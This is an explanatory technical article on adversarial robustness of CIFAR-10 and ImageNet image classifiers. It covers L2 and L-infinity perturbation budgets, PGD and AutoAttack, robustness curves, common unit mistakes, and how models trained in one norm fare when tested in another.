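# Training and testing image classifiers against the same L2 perturbation budget

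## What does it mean to train and test against the same L2 budget?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning model misclassify it. In images, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, show a photograph of a pig that a neural network labels as an airliner once faint noise is added. Random noise seldom has this effect. An attacker calculates the noise, usually using the model itself, though noise calculated on a separately trained network can also work against the model.

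Adversarial training is the standard defence. The developer alters the training images to mislead the model, keeping each change within a fixed limit, and trains the model to classify them correctly anyway. A tester then attacks the finished model, also within a fixed limit, using images that were not used in training. The evaluation is matched when both limits use the same measure of a change's size and the same maximum.

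Much of this testing uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in 10 classes (such as airplanes, frogs and trucks), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so a classifier receives it as 3,072 numbers. Software usually scales these to between 0 and 1.

### Norm, radius and threat model

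A perturbation, written δ, is the list of changes an attacker makes to those 3,072 pixel values. A norm measures the size of that list as a single number. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value.

The L2 and L-infinity norms of the same perturbation can differ a lot. If an attacker changes only one pixel value, by 0.5, both norms are 0.5. If the attacker changes 100 pixel values by 0.05 each, the L2 norm is still 0.5 (the square root of 100 × 0.0025), but the L-infinity norm is only 0.05. An L2 limit therefore lets the attacker choose between a few large changes and many small ones, while an L-infinity limit caps the change to each value, however many values change.

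The perturbation budget, or radius ε, is the size of the largest perturbation allowed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets it at 0.5 for the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, a small change for a whole image, and ranks models at that value on a public leaderboard.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, use "threat model" to mean the norm and radius together, which define the set of changes an attacker may make. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use the term more broadly, for assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The usual L2 test makes assumptions about all three, though papers tend to state only the norm and radius. It assumes that the attacker succeeds by causing any wrong label, knows the whole model, including its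 weights (the "white-box" setting), and may change the image by up to the radius. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also require in their definition that the result be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

Training and testing both rely on the assumption that a perturbation within the L2 radius does not change an image's true class. A slightly altered image of a frog still shows a frog, so any other label is an error.

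### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y of image x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average. With an L2 limit, their objective reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\right]$$

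For one image and fixed weights, the maximum in the formula is the worst loss that any perturbation within the radius can produce. The expectation averages this loss over the data distribution D, or in practice over the training images. The minimum then picks the weights that make this average smallest. Mądry and colleagues trained with an L-infinity limit, but the formula also works with an L2 limit, which changes only the set of perturbations under the "max".

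That inner maximization is the attack. Testing poses the same inner problem on the test images, but with the model's weights fixed. In a matched evaluation, training and testing take the maximum over the same set of perturbations.

Training alternates between the two parts. The loop in the lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues takes a batch of images, computes a worst-case perturbation for each one against the current weights, and then moves the weights a little way down the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images. This last step needs justification because the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, provides it under certain conditions by showing that the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the maximising point. Neural networks with the usual components violate those conditions, and the attack finds only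 an approximate maximum. The 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues therefore relies on experimental evidence, reporting that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

A very low value of the objective would guarantee that no allowed perturbation fools the model, because even the worst one would cause only a small loss. But exact methods for finding the worst perturbation do not scale to large networks, so researchers use an attack to approximate it. The attack may miss a worse perturbation, so a low loss under the attack does not guarantee that the model is robust.

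### Projected gradient descent in the L2 norm

The usual stand-in is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a gradient step and projects the result back into the allowed ball. The attack increases the loss, so the "descent" is on the negative of the loss. The L2 version in Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, works as follows.

1. Draw a random direction and a random length between 0 and ε, and shift the image by that length in that direction. Clip the result to valid pixel values.
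2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The weights stay as they are.
3. Divide the gradient by its own L2 norm, so that its length is 1, and add α times the result to the current image. The number α is the step size.
4. Measure the total perturbation, from the original image to the current one. If its L2 norm exceeds ε, multiply the perturbation by ε and divide it by that norm, which puts it back on the surface of the ball. Otherwise leave it alone.
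5. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1, and return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

The random start matters more over the whole of training than for any one batch. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, because each image gets a new starting point in every later pass through the data.

Dividing the gradient by its norm keeps only its direction, so every step has length α before projection and clipping. This is useful when a model is very confident, because the gradient can then be tiny. It does not help when the gradient is exactly zero. Croce and Hein point out that rounding can cause this when the model puts nearly all its probability on the correct class.

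The choice of norm affects the direction of each PGD step as well as the projection. At each step, PGD takes the move within the allowed set that lines up best with the gradient. In an L2 ball, that move is the gradient scaled to the step size. In an L-infinity ball, it is the sign of the gradient scaled to the step size, which changes every pixel value by the same amount regardless of how much each one affects the loss.

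An image with only two pixel values, both 0.4, keeps the arithmetic simple. In this example, ε = 0.5 and α = 0.3, and the perturbation begins at (0, 0) because there is no random start.

Suppose the first gradient is (3, 4). Its L2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the normalised gradient is (0.6, 0.8), and a step of 0.3 moves the perturbation to (0.18, 0.24). This perturbation has length 0.3, which is within the radius, so it needs no rescaling.

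Suppose the gradient at the new point is (0, 1). It already has length 1, so the step adds (0, 0.3) and the perturbation becomes (0.18, 0.54). Its length is now √(0.0324 + 0.2916), about 0.569, which exceeds the budget of 0.5. Multiplying by 0.5/0.569 brings the perturbation back to about (0.158, 0.474), whose length is 0.5.

The change to the first pixel value shrank from 0.18 to 0.158, even though the second gradient did not involve that value. All pixel values share a single L2 budget, so a larger change to one leaves less room to change the others.

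Clipping doesn't change the altered image, (0.558, 0.874), because it is already valid. If the second pixel value had started at 0.7, clipping would have stopped it at 1, a change of only 0.3, and the perturbation's length would have been about 0.34. Clipping never moves a perturbation out of the ball, because it only moves values back towards the original image, but it can leave part of the budget unused.

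### Robust accuracy, and why attacks only bound it from above

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the threat model. The "robust accuracy" that papers report is a weaker measure, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack within the threat model.

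Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, because anyone can check that the perturbation fits inside the radius and that the label is wrong. But the search can miss a perturbation that works, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust. Each miss wrongly adds an image to the robust count, so a weak attack inflates the measured accuracy.

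Computing the true robust accuracy is impractical. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (in effect, intractable at scale) even for single-layer networks. Certified methods give a lower limit by proving, for some images, that no perturbation in the ball can cause a misclassification. That limit is often far too low, particularly when the developer did not train the model with certification in mind. RobustBench leaves it out and reports only upper limits.

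To make the upper limit tighter, a tester can run several different attacks and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled for this purpose, is a fixed set of four:

- APGD with cross-entropy loss is a form of PGD that starts with large steps and halves the step size when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD runs the same search towards each of nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss (the "difference of logits ratio") that does not change when someone rescales the model's outputs.
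- Targeted FAB is a minimum-norm attack, meaning that it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, again for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all and searches at random, guided only by the model's output scores, for up to 5,000 queries.

The three gradient-based attacks use 100 iterations per run and the same settings for every model. They need no tuning, which removes one common way of overstating a model's robustness.

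One of Croce and Hein's results at L2 radius 0.5 illustrates this. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model by Engstrom and colleagues, trained for L2 robustness, on the whole test set. Its clean accuracy was 90.83%. Individually, in the order above, the four attacks gave robust accuracies of 69.62%, 69.24%, 69.46% and 80.92%. Combined, they gave 69.24%. A tester who used only Square Attack would have reported a robust accuracy almost 12 points too high and could not have detected the error from that result alone. The true robust accuracy may be lower than 69.24% but cannot be higher.

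Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack includes no way to tell how close its result is to the worst case, so a high score may come from a robust model or from a search that missed adversarial examples.

### The robustness curve

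A robust accuracy belongs to one radius. Plotting it against every test radius gives the robustness curve. Scionis and colleagues define it through distances. For each test image x in a set of N images, let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong. Then

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{x : d(x)>\varepsilon\}$$

which is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε. An image that the model already gets wrong has distance 0. Take five images with distances 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1. At radius 0 the curve stands at 80%, which is the clean accuracy. At 0.5 it has fallen to 40%, since only the last two images survive, and at 1.1 it reaches zero. The curve can never rise, because a larger ball contains every perturbation that a smaller one does. (Risse and colleagues plot the error instead of the accuracy, so their curves climb.)

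Minimum-norm attacks suit this purpose well because they return a distance for each image, and one set of distances gives the whole curve. These distances can be too long but never too short, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one, for the same reason that a single measured accuracy does.

A test at radius 0.5 gives only one point on the curve of robust error against radius. Risse and colleagues use a toy dataset to show that the ranking of two classifiers can depend on the radius chosen. At some radius ε, one classifier makes no robust errors while the other fails on half the points; at 2ε, the first fails on every point and the second still fails on half. The ranking also reversed in their CIFAR-10 experiments with L-infinity attacks. At radius 1/255, a model from ordinary adversarial training had a lower robust error than a model trained with a certified "robust loss" (0.38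 against 0.43), but at 4/255 it had a higher one (0.68 against 0.57). *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about comparisons at a single budget, and also about comparisons at a single number of attack iterations.

### What can differ between training and testing

Training and testing each involve an attack, and the two attacks can differ in norm, radius, algorithm and number of steps. Matched evaluation uses the same norm and radius for both, but the algorithm and number of steps may differ.

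Cross-norm evaluation tests a model in a different norm from the one used in training, while cross-radius evaluation keeps the norm but changes the radius. Both can be informative, but neither tests the claim that the training was meant to support. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that is claimed to be robust to L2 perturbations up to 1.5. Fooling it with an L-infinity perturbation of 0.1 is useful research and may show that the defence is of limited use in practice, but they do not count this as a break because the claim did not cover L-infinity perturbations. RobustBench likewise tests submitted models under the threat models used in their training.

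The attack algorithm and the number of steps usually differ between training and testing. Training repeats the attack for every batch, so a fast attack is attractive, while a test happens once and can use a more thorough search. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model with 7 PGD steps and used 20 for their hardest PGD test, in the same norm and at the same radius. That is a matched evaluation, as is testing a model trained with plain PGD against AutoAttack, provided that the norm and radius agree.

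Two testers who both run L2 PGD at radius 0.5 may search the same ball quite differently if they use different attack libraries and leave the other settings at their defaults. Torchattacks defaults to 10 steps with a step size of α = 0.2, regardless of ε. Foolbox defaults to 50 steps with a step size of 0.025 × ε. At radius 0.5 that is 0.0125, a sixteenth of the Torchattacks step.

Budgets can also be compared directly only when they use the same pixel scale. Mądry and colleagues write their CIFAR-10 radius as 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, while Croce and Hein write the same radius as 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. An L2 radius of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale would be 127.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

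The word "iterations" is especially confusing because papers use it for two different loops. The attack loop changes the image at each step while the weights stay fixed, and the training loop updates the weights once per batch. The lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues use the same letter, t, to count both.

Training involves far more weight updates than there are attack steps in each update. Suppose a developer trains on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images, with 10 attack steps per batch. One pass over the 50,000 training images takes 391 updates and 3,910 attack steps. After 200 passes, the model has had 78,200 updates, each based on a 10-step search. Doubling the attack steps lengthens each search and nearly doubles the computation per update, while doubling the number of updates gives the weights twice as many chances to change without lengthening the search. Testing involves no updates,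 so "100 iterations" in a description of AutoAttack can only mean attack steps.

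## How large is an L2 change of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image?

With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L2 radius of 0.5 allows any perturbation whose squared changes across the image's 3,072 values sum to at most 0.5² = 0.25.

### Spreading or concentrating the change

If the attacker changes every value by the same amount a, the L2 norm is a × √3,072, or about 55.4a. For a norm of 0.5, a is about 0.0090. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and on that scale the change is 2.3 levels, or 2.3/255. The attacker could brighten the whole picture by two levels, which gives a norm of 0.43, but not by three, which gives 0.65 and exceeds the budget.

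An attacker who uses the whole budget on one value can move it by 0.5, half its range. This is always possible, because any number between 0 and 1 is at least 0.5 from one end. If the attacker changes the red, green and blue values of a single pixel equally, each can move by 0.29, or about 74 levels.

Between these extremes, the attacker can, for example, change 254 values by 8/255 each, because 0.25 divided by (8/255)² is about 254. That is about one value in twelve, enough to cover a patch of 9 by 9 pixels in all three colours. PGD's L2 steps follow the gradient and usually produce less regular changes.

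### Comparison with an L-infinity radius of 8/255

Croce and colleagues set a radius of 8/255 for L-infinity tests on CIFAR-10, which lets an attacker change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the L2 norm of the perturbation is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. This is about three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.5. But the L2 budget allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, about 16 times the L-infinity limit, so neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other.

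Two hypothetical classifiers show why this matters. The first depends on a single pixel value and changes its prediction when that value moves by 0.2. An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can fool it, but an L-infinity attacker limited to 8/255 cannot. The second depends on the average brightness of the image and changes its prediction when the average moves by 5/255. The L-infinity attacker can fool it by shifting every value by 5/255, but the L2 attacker cannot, because shifting the average that far requires a perturbation with an L2 norm of at least 1.09.

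The cube has more than 10^690 times the volume of the L2 ball, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values. For some models, including the first classifier, the ball is still not the easier test.

In practice, models tend to score higher at L2 0.5 than at L-infinity 8/255. MadryLab, a research group at MIT, released several versions of ResNet-50, a common network design, including the L2 model by Engstrom and colleagues that Croce and Hein attacked. Against 100-step PGD, the version trained and tested at L2 0.5 had a robust accuracy of 70.11%, while the version trained and tested at L-infinity 8/255 had 53.29%. This is an experimental result for two trained models. It does not follow from the geometry, because the L2 ball does not lie inside the cube. If it did, any given model would be at least as robust in the ball as in the cube.

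### Mistakes with units

A radius of 128/255 is 0.50196, slightly more than 0.5, because half of 255 is 127.5. The difference can affect a close ranking. The accuracy of MadryLab's L2 0.5 model falls from 70.11% at radius 0.5 to 40.22% at radius 1.0. If accuracy fell linearly between those radii, the extra 0.00196 would lower it by about 0.12 percentage points, or 12 of the 10,000 test images. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an early edition of the leaderboard, notes a similar discrepancy in its L-infinity table, where six entries used 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255.

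Confusing the two pixel scales has much worse effects. If a tester enters 0.5 in code that works with values from 0 to 255, the radius is 255 times too small, and almost any model would look robust. An image with whole-number values could not change at all within that radius, because changing one value by one level already gives an L2 norm of 1. The opposite mistake, entering 127.5 in code that works with values from 0 to 1, removes the limit altogether, because the largest L2 distance between two images on that scale, from all black to all white, is 55.4.

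The third common mistake is to run the attack on normalised images without rescaling the radius. Many classifiers begin by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so the radius is then in standard deviations instead of pixel values. If the standard deviation is 0.25 in every channel, an L2 radius of 0.5 after normalisation allows a change of only 0.125 in pixel values, and the tester would need a radius of 2 to get the intended budget. MadryLab's L2 0.5 model has a robust accuracy of 70.11% at radius 0.5 and 82.31% at radius 0.25, so mistakenly testing it at 0.125 would give a score of at least 82.31%.

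If the standard deviations differ between channels, no single radius can correct the error, because a ball in the normalised values is an ellipsoid in the pixel values. A tester can avoid the problem by making normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack changes the pixel values themselves.

### Why the radius does not carry over to other image sizes

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that classifiers usually process at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, which is 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose someone enlarges a perturbed CIFAR-10 image to this size by replacing each pixel with a 7-by-7 block of identical pixels. The picture and the perturbation look the same, only bigger. But each squared change now appears 49 times in the sum, so the L2 norm is √49 = 7 times as large, and a perturbation of 0.5 becomes one of 3.5. The L-infinity norm stays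 the same.

The usual L2 radius for ImageNet is 3.0, which MadryLab used for training and Croce and Hein used for testing. Spread evenly, it changes each value by about 2.0/255, slightly less than 0.5 does on CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.5 on ImageNet would change each value by only 0.33/255. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, tested ImageNet models at 1.0 and noted that this still allows a smaller change per pixel than 0.5 does on CIFAR-10. The table shows both ways of distributing the change for several radii.

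| Images | L2 radius | Change per value, spread evenly | Number of values that can move by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.46/255 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.15/255 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 2.30/255 | 254 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 4.60/255 | 1,016 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 254 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 1,016 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 1.97/255 | 9,144 |

The last column depends only on the radius, so on either dataset a budget of 0.5 can change 254 values by 8/255 each. Those values make up 8% of a CIFAR-10 image but less than 0.2% of an ImageNet one. CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, has images the same size as CIFAR-10's, and Croce and colleagues use 0.5 for both.

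### How 0.5 became the convention

A radius of 0.5 seems to have become standard because researchers kept reusing it. MadryLab released CIFAR-10 models trained at L2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and RobustBench dates its entry for the 0.5 model to September 2019. The documentation for *robustness*, the MadryLab package behind these models, also uses 0.5 in its example training run.

In the 2020 paper that introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein tested five CIFAR-10 models, including MadryLab's, at an L2 radius of 0.5. The early RobustBench leaderboard used the same radius and listed all five, along with three newer models and an ordinary model for comparison. RobustBench describes its leaderboard as an extended copy of the AutoAttack leaderboard, which Croce also maintained.

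None of this explains why the number should be 0.5 rather than, say, 0.4. Croce and colleagues write that they use radii from earlier research, and that researchers choose these so that the true label stays the same. Risse and colleagues, writing the same year, knew of no published reasons for the usual values.

Researchers also used other radii. Risse and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 models trained at an L2 radius of 0.1, which they also describe as a typical radius for testing. An attacker who spreads that change evenly can alter each value by less than half a level. MadryLab tested its models at radii up to 2.0. Results at different radii are hard to compare, particularly when a paper reports only one. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for a single radius.

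### Can people see the change, and does it alter the class?

A change can be visible without altering the class. If an attacker raises the red value of one pixel in a picture of a frog from 0.2 to 0.7, a viewer may well notice a coloured dot, but the picture still shows a frog. The test requires only that the class stay the same. Papers often argue that it does by saying that the change is imperceptible, which is a stronger claim.

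*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) assumes that L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are imperceptible and so cannot change the true label. It calls 16/255 moderate. If that is right, an L2 perturbation of 0.5 is also imperceptible when the attacker spreads it evenly over the image, because each value then changes by only about 2.3/255. The assumption doesn't cover L2 perturbations that concentrate the change in a few values.

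In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial perturbations of 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's classification, then for the smallest one at right angles to the first, and so on. Each new perturbation tended to be larger than the last. The perturbations became noticeable at about the 20th direction for an adversarially trained network and after the 50th for an ordinary one, so the closest adversarial examples were not noticeable for either network.

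This ranking follows the order in which the search found the perturbations, so it doesn't give an L2 length at which people begin to notice a change. A single length is unlikely to work for every image and direction.

Larger perturbations can make an image look like something else. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) shows CIFAR-10 adversarial examples, made by attacking a robustly trained model, that visually resemble another class. The paper describes them as cherry-picked. They suggest that fooling a robust model sometimes requires changing what a person would see in the image, in which case the model is not making a mistake when its prediction changes too. They are not evidence that this happens within 0.5, because the attacks looked for the smallest perturbation that worked and had no fixed radius.

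Risse and colleagues measured L2 distances between real photographs in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, after removing duplicates, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The smallest distance between classes was 3.61, more than seven times the radius of 0.5, and the largest was 18.57. Turning one of the two closest photographs into the other would take a root-mean-square change of about 17/255 per pixel value.

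Balls of radius 0.5 around images of different classes in this sample therefore do not overlap, because two such balls can meet only if their centres are at most 1.0 apart. If they did overlap, an image in the shared region would need two labels, and no classifier could be fully robust on both originals. No overlap would appear until the radius reached about 1.8, so low robust accuracy at 0.5 is not caused by photographs from different classes being too close together.

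This does not show that every image keeps its correct label after a change of 0.5. The nearest photograph of another class may be 3.61 away, but a person might stop recognising a blurry frog after a much smaller change, even if the result doesn't match another photograph in the dataset. A larger sample could also contain closer pairs. To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask people to label images with the worst perturbations of length 0.5.

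### One harmful point is enough

An image counts as lost if any perturbation in the ball is harmful, however rare such perturbations are. Olivier and Raj illustrate this with a hypothetical defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. Its true robust accuracy would be 0%, the same as for a model with no defence.

They wanted to measure the difference between such models, but random sampling cannot do it because harmful perturbations fill so little of an L2 ball that random draws would almost never find one. Instead, they choose a random direction and allow the attacker only perturbations of length 0.5 that lie within a certain angle of it. They then use PGD to look for the smallest angle at which the attack succeeds. The average of this angle over 100 random directions is the image's "adversarial sparsity", which can range from 0 to π radians. A larger angle means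 the attacker has to search more widely.

Olivier and Raj calculated this only for images that a model fails on, using the first 1,000 such images in the CIFAR-10 test set. The average was 0.180 radians (about 10 degrees) for an ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and 0.553 radians (about 32 degrees) for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training. In terms of L2 distance, changing a random perturbation of length 0.5 by about 0.09 is typically enough to make it harmful to the ordinary model, compared with about 0.27 for the adversarially trained one. So even on the images where adversarial training failed, it had made harmful perturbations harder to find.

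The measure also distinguishes between models that all score 0%. Versions of the ordinary ResNet-18 trained with different data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping or mixing them) ranged from 0.157 to 0.272. Three older defences that alter the image before classification did no better than the undefended model at L2 0.5, and neither did a combination of two of them. Olivier and Raj conclude that any apparent L2 robustness from these defences probably came from making the gradients less useful to the attack, not from removing harmful perturbations.

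Among strong models, higher robust accuracy did not reliably go with a larger angle. One model had a robust accuracy of 76.2% and a sparsity of 0.515, while the simple adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 67.3% and 0.553. Each sparsity figure is an average over only the images that model fails on, so the two averages describe different sets of images. Better training may first correct the failures on images with the fewest harmful perturbations, leaving the harder images and lowering the average.

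The angle does not measure what share of the ball is harmful. If half of all perturbations were harmful but all lay on the same side, the angle would be zero for half the random directions and could be large for many others, so the average would understate how many perturbations are harmful. Olivier and Raj therefore use angles to compare the number of harmful perturbations between two models only if the harmful regions around the models' images have a similar width. They assumed this in their experiments and did not measure it.

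They also considered only perturbations that use the whole budget, which lie on the surface of the ball. When they varied the radius for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the angle generally shrank as the radius grew, but it had a small peak at 0.5, the radius used in training. They suggest that for some images, training had removed harmful perturbations of length 0.5 but not shorter ones. Such an image still counts as an error in a test at radius 0.5, because the attacker may use any perturbation inside the ball.

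## What happens when a model is tested in a norm it was not trained for?

The model usually does worse than one trained for that norm. The gap can be a few percentage points, or so large that the model has almost no protection left. Linear classifiers show where the gap comes from, because the distance from an input to their decision boundary has an exact formula in every norm.

### The linear case

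A two-class linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and picks a class by whether the total, the score s, is above or below zero. An attacker has to push s past zero. The best direction for doing so in each norm is that of a PGD step with the list of weights, w, as the gradient.

- With an L2 limit, a perturbation of length r moves the score by r times the L2 norm of w.
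- With an L-infinity limit, a change of r to every value moves the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm of w.
- With a limit on the L1 norm of the perturbation (the sum of the absolute changes), the attacker spends everything on the value with the largest weight.

The distances to the boundary are therefore

$$d_2=\frac{|s|}{\|w\|_2},\qquad d_\infty=\frac{|s|}{\|w\|_1},\qquad d_1=\frac{|s|}{\max_i|w_i|}$$

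The norm in each denominator is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual.

Take two classifiers with 100 input values. Classifier A uses only the first value, with weights w = (1, 0, ..., 0), and its score on some image is 0.6. Classifier B gives every value a weight of 0.1 and has a score of 0.8. Both weight vectors have an L2 norm of 1, but the L1 norm is 1 for A and 10 for B.

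| Classifier | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (one large weight) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B (100 small weights) | 8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

B is more robust than A to L2 perturbations but much less robust to L-infinity perturbations. An attacker can fool only A at an L2 radius of 0.7 and only B at an L-infinity radius of 0.1.

Adversarial training pushes a linear classifier towards one pattern or the other. An L2 attacker with radius ε lowers the margin on a correctly classified image by ε times the L2 norm of w, so training against that attacker penalises a large L2 norm. Training against an L-infinity attacker penalises a large L1 norm, which tends to drive many weights to zero, as in A.

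A neural network behaves roughly like a linear model near any one image, with the gradient in place of w. The formulas therefore give estimates for the network, which become less accurate as the radius grows because the gradient changes with distance from the image.

Any CIFAR-10 classifier that is truly robust to L2 perturbations of norm up to 0.5 is also robust to L-infinity perturbations of up to 2.3/255, because these always have an L2 norm below 0.5. The L2 result gives no guarantee at the usual L-infinity radius of 8/255.

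### A proof that some data force a choice

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that for one kind of artificial data, no classifier is safe in both norms.

Each example in their data has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, along with one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals y with some probability p₀ of at least one half, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. When d is large, each weak feature carries very little information about the label, though their sum can carry a lot.

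With d = 10,000 and α = 2, for example, η is 0.02. The sum of the weak features then averages 200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100. Its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with a radius of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 2η, which turns an average of 200 into −200 and cuts the accuracy to about 2%. An L1 attacker with a radius of 2 can move the sum by only 2, which barely changes the accuracy. If the classifier uses the strong feature instead, the L-infinity attacker can't change the prediction, but the L1 attacker can always flip it.

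By the theorem, every classifier has an average error of at least one half across the two attacks at these radii (2η in L-infinity and 2 in L1), so no classifier does better than always guessing the same class.

The L1 and L-infinity attackers can give the two classes identical distributions. Suppose the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of the positive examples, and the L-infinity attacker shifts the weak features of the negative examples. Both classes then have weak features with mean +η and a strong feature that is −1 with probability p₀, so a classifier that labels 90% of one class correctly mislabels 90% of the other. The same argument works with the classes swapped.

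The result holds for any classifier, however complex, but only for this distribution and for radii at least this large. Tramèr and Boneh note that such data are much simpler than real data and need not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They extend the theorem to other pairs of dual norms, but this excludes L2, which is its own dual. The argument still applies to an L2 attacker with a radius of 2, who can also flip the strong feature. But reversing the weak features takes an L2 perturbation of size 2α, so if α is 1 or less, the L2 attacker can keep every classifier from beating chance without an L-infinity attacker. L2 and L-infinity conflict in these data only when α is greater than 1.

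The trade-off was much milder on photographs. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model against L-infinity attacks of radius 4/255. It scored 71.0% against those attacks, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between that attack and an L1 attack of radius 2000/255 (about 7.8). A second model, trained on whichever attack gave the higher loss for each image, scored 61.1% against the same choice of attacks. Without any trade-off it could have reached 66.2%, the lower of the scores of two separate models, each trained and tested in one of the norms. Training for both norms therefore left the score about five points below that limit, a much smaller loss than the theorem's drop to chance.

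### Three training norms on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, trained a variant of ResNet-18 in each of three norms and tested every version in all three. The radii were 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. They tested with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the last column counts only images that the model still classifies correctly under attack in all three norms.

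| Trained at | Clean accuracy | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 0.5 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 12 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

In each column, the model trained for that test scores highest, but the margins vary. The best and worst models are 9 points apart at L2 0.5 and 53 points apart at L1 12. Training in L-infinity gives almost no protection in L1, while training in L2 gives some protection in both other norms.

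Comparing one model's scores across a row is less informative, because the L2 test at 0.5 is easier for most models. For example, the L-infinity model scores higher in L2 than in its own norm, even though it comes last of the three models in L2 and leads the other two by at least 20 points in its own norm.

The ResNet-18's accuracy also varied less between runs in the norm it was trained for. Over three runs of L2 training, the standard deviation was 0.1 points at L2 0.5, compared with 1.8 in L-infinity and 1.6 in L1. For a wider network, it was 0.4 points or less in every norm. Croce and Hein trained the wider network with a different loss and schedule. After L2 training, it scored 2.2 points higher than the ResNet-18 at L2 0.5, but 8.6 points higher in L-infinity and 10.8 in L1.

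The gap is even larger in their ImageNet results. They tested two models that another team had trained against L-infinity perturbations, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). At L-infinity 4/255, the ResNet-50 scored 36.7% and the transformer 35.6%. At an L2 radius of 2, the ResNet-50 scored 15.6% and the transformer 40.1%, a 24.5-point gap that could not have been predicted from their similar L-infinity scores.

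### L2 robustness without L2 attacks

A model can do well in L2 without training on L2 attacks. Croce and Hein propose a method that uses either an L1 or an L-infinity attack on each training batch. Their ResNet-18 trained with it scored 66.4% at L2 0.5, 2.3 points below the one trained in L2. It scored 42.4% against all three attacks, about twice the score of any model in the table.

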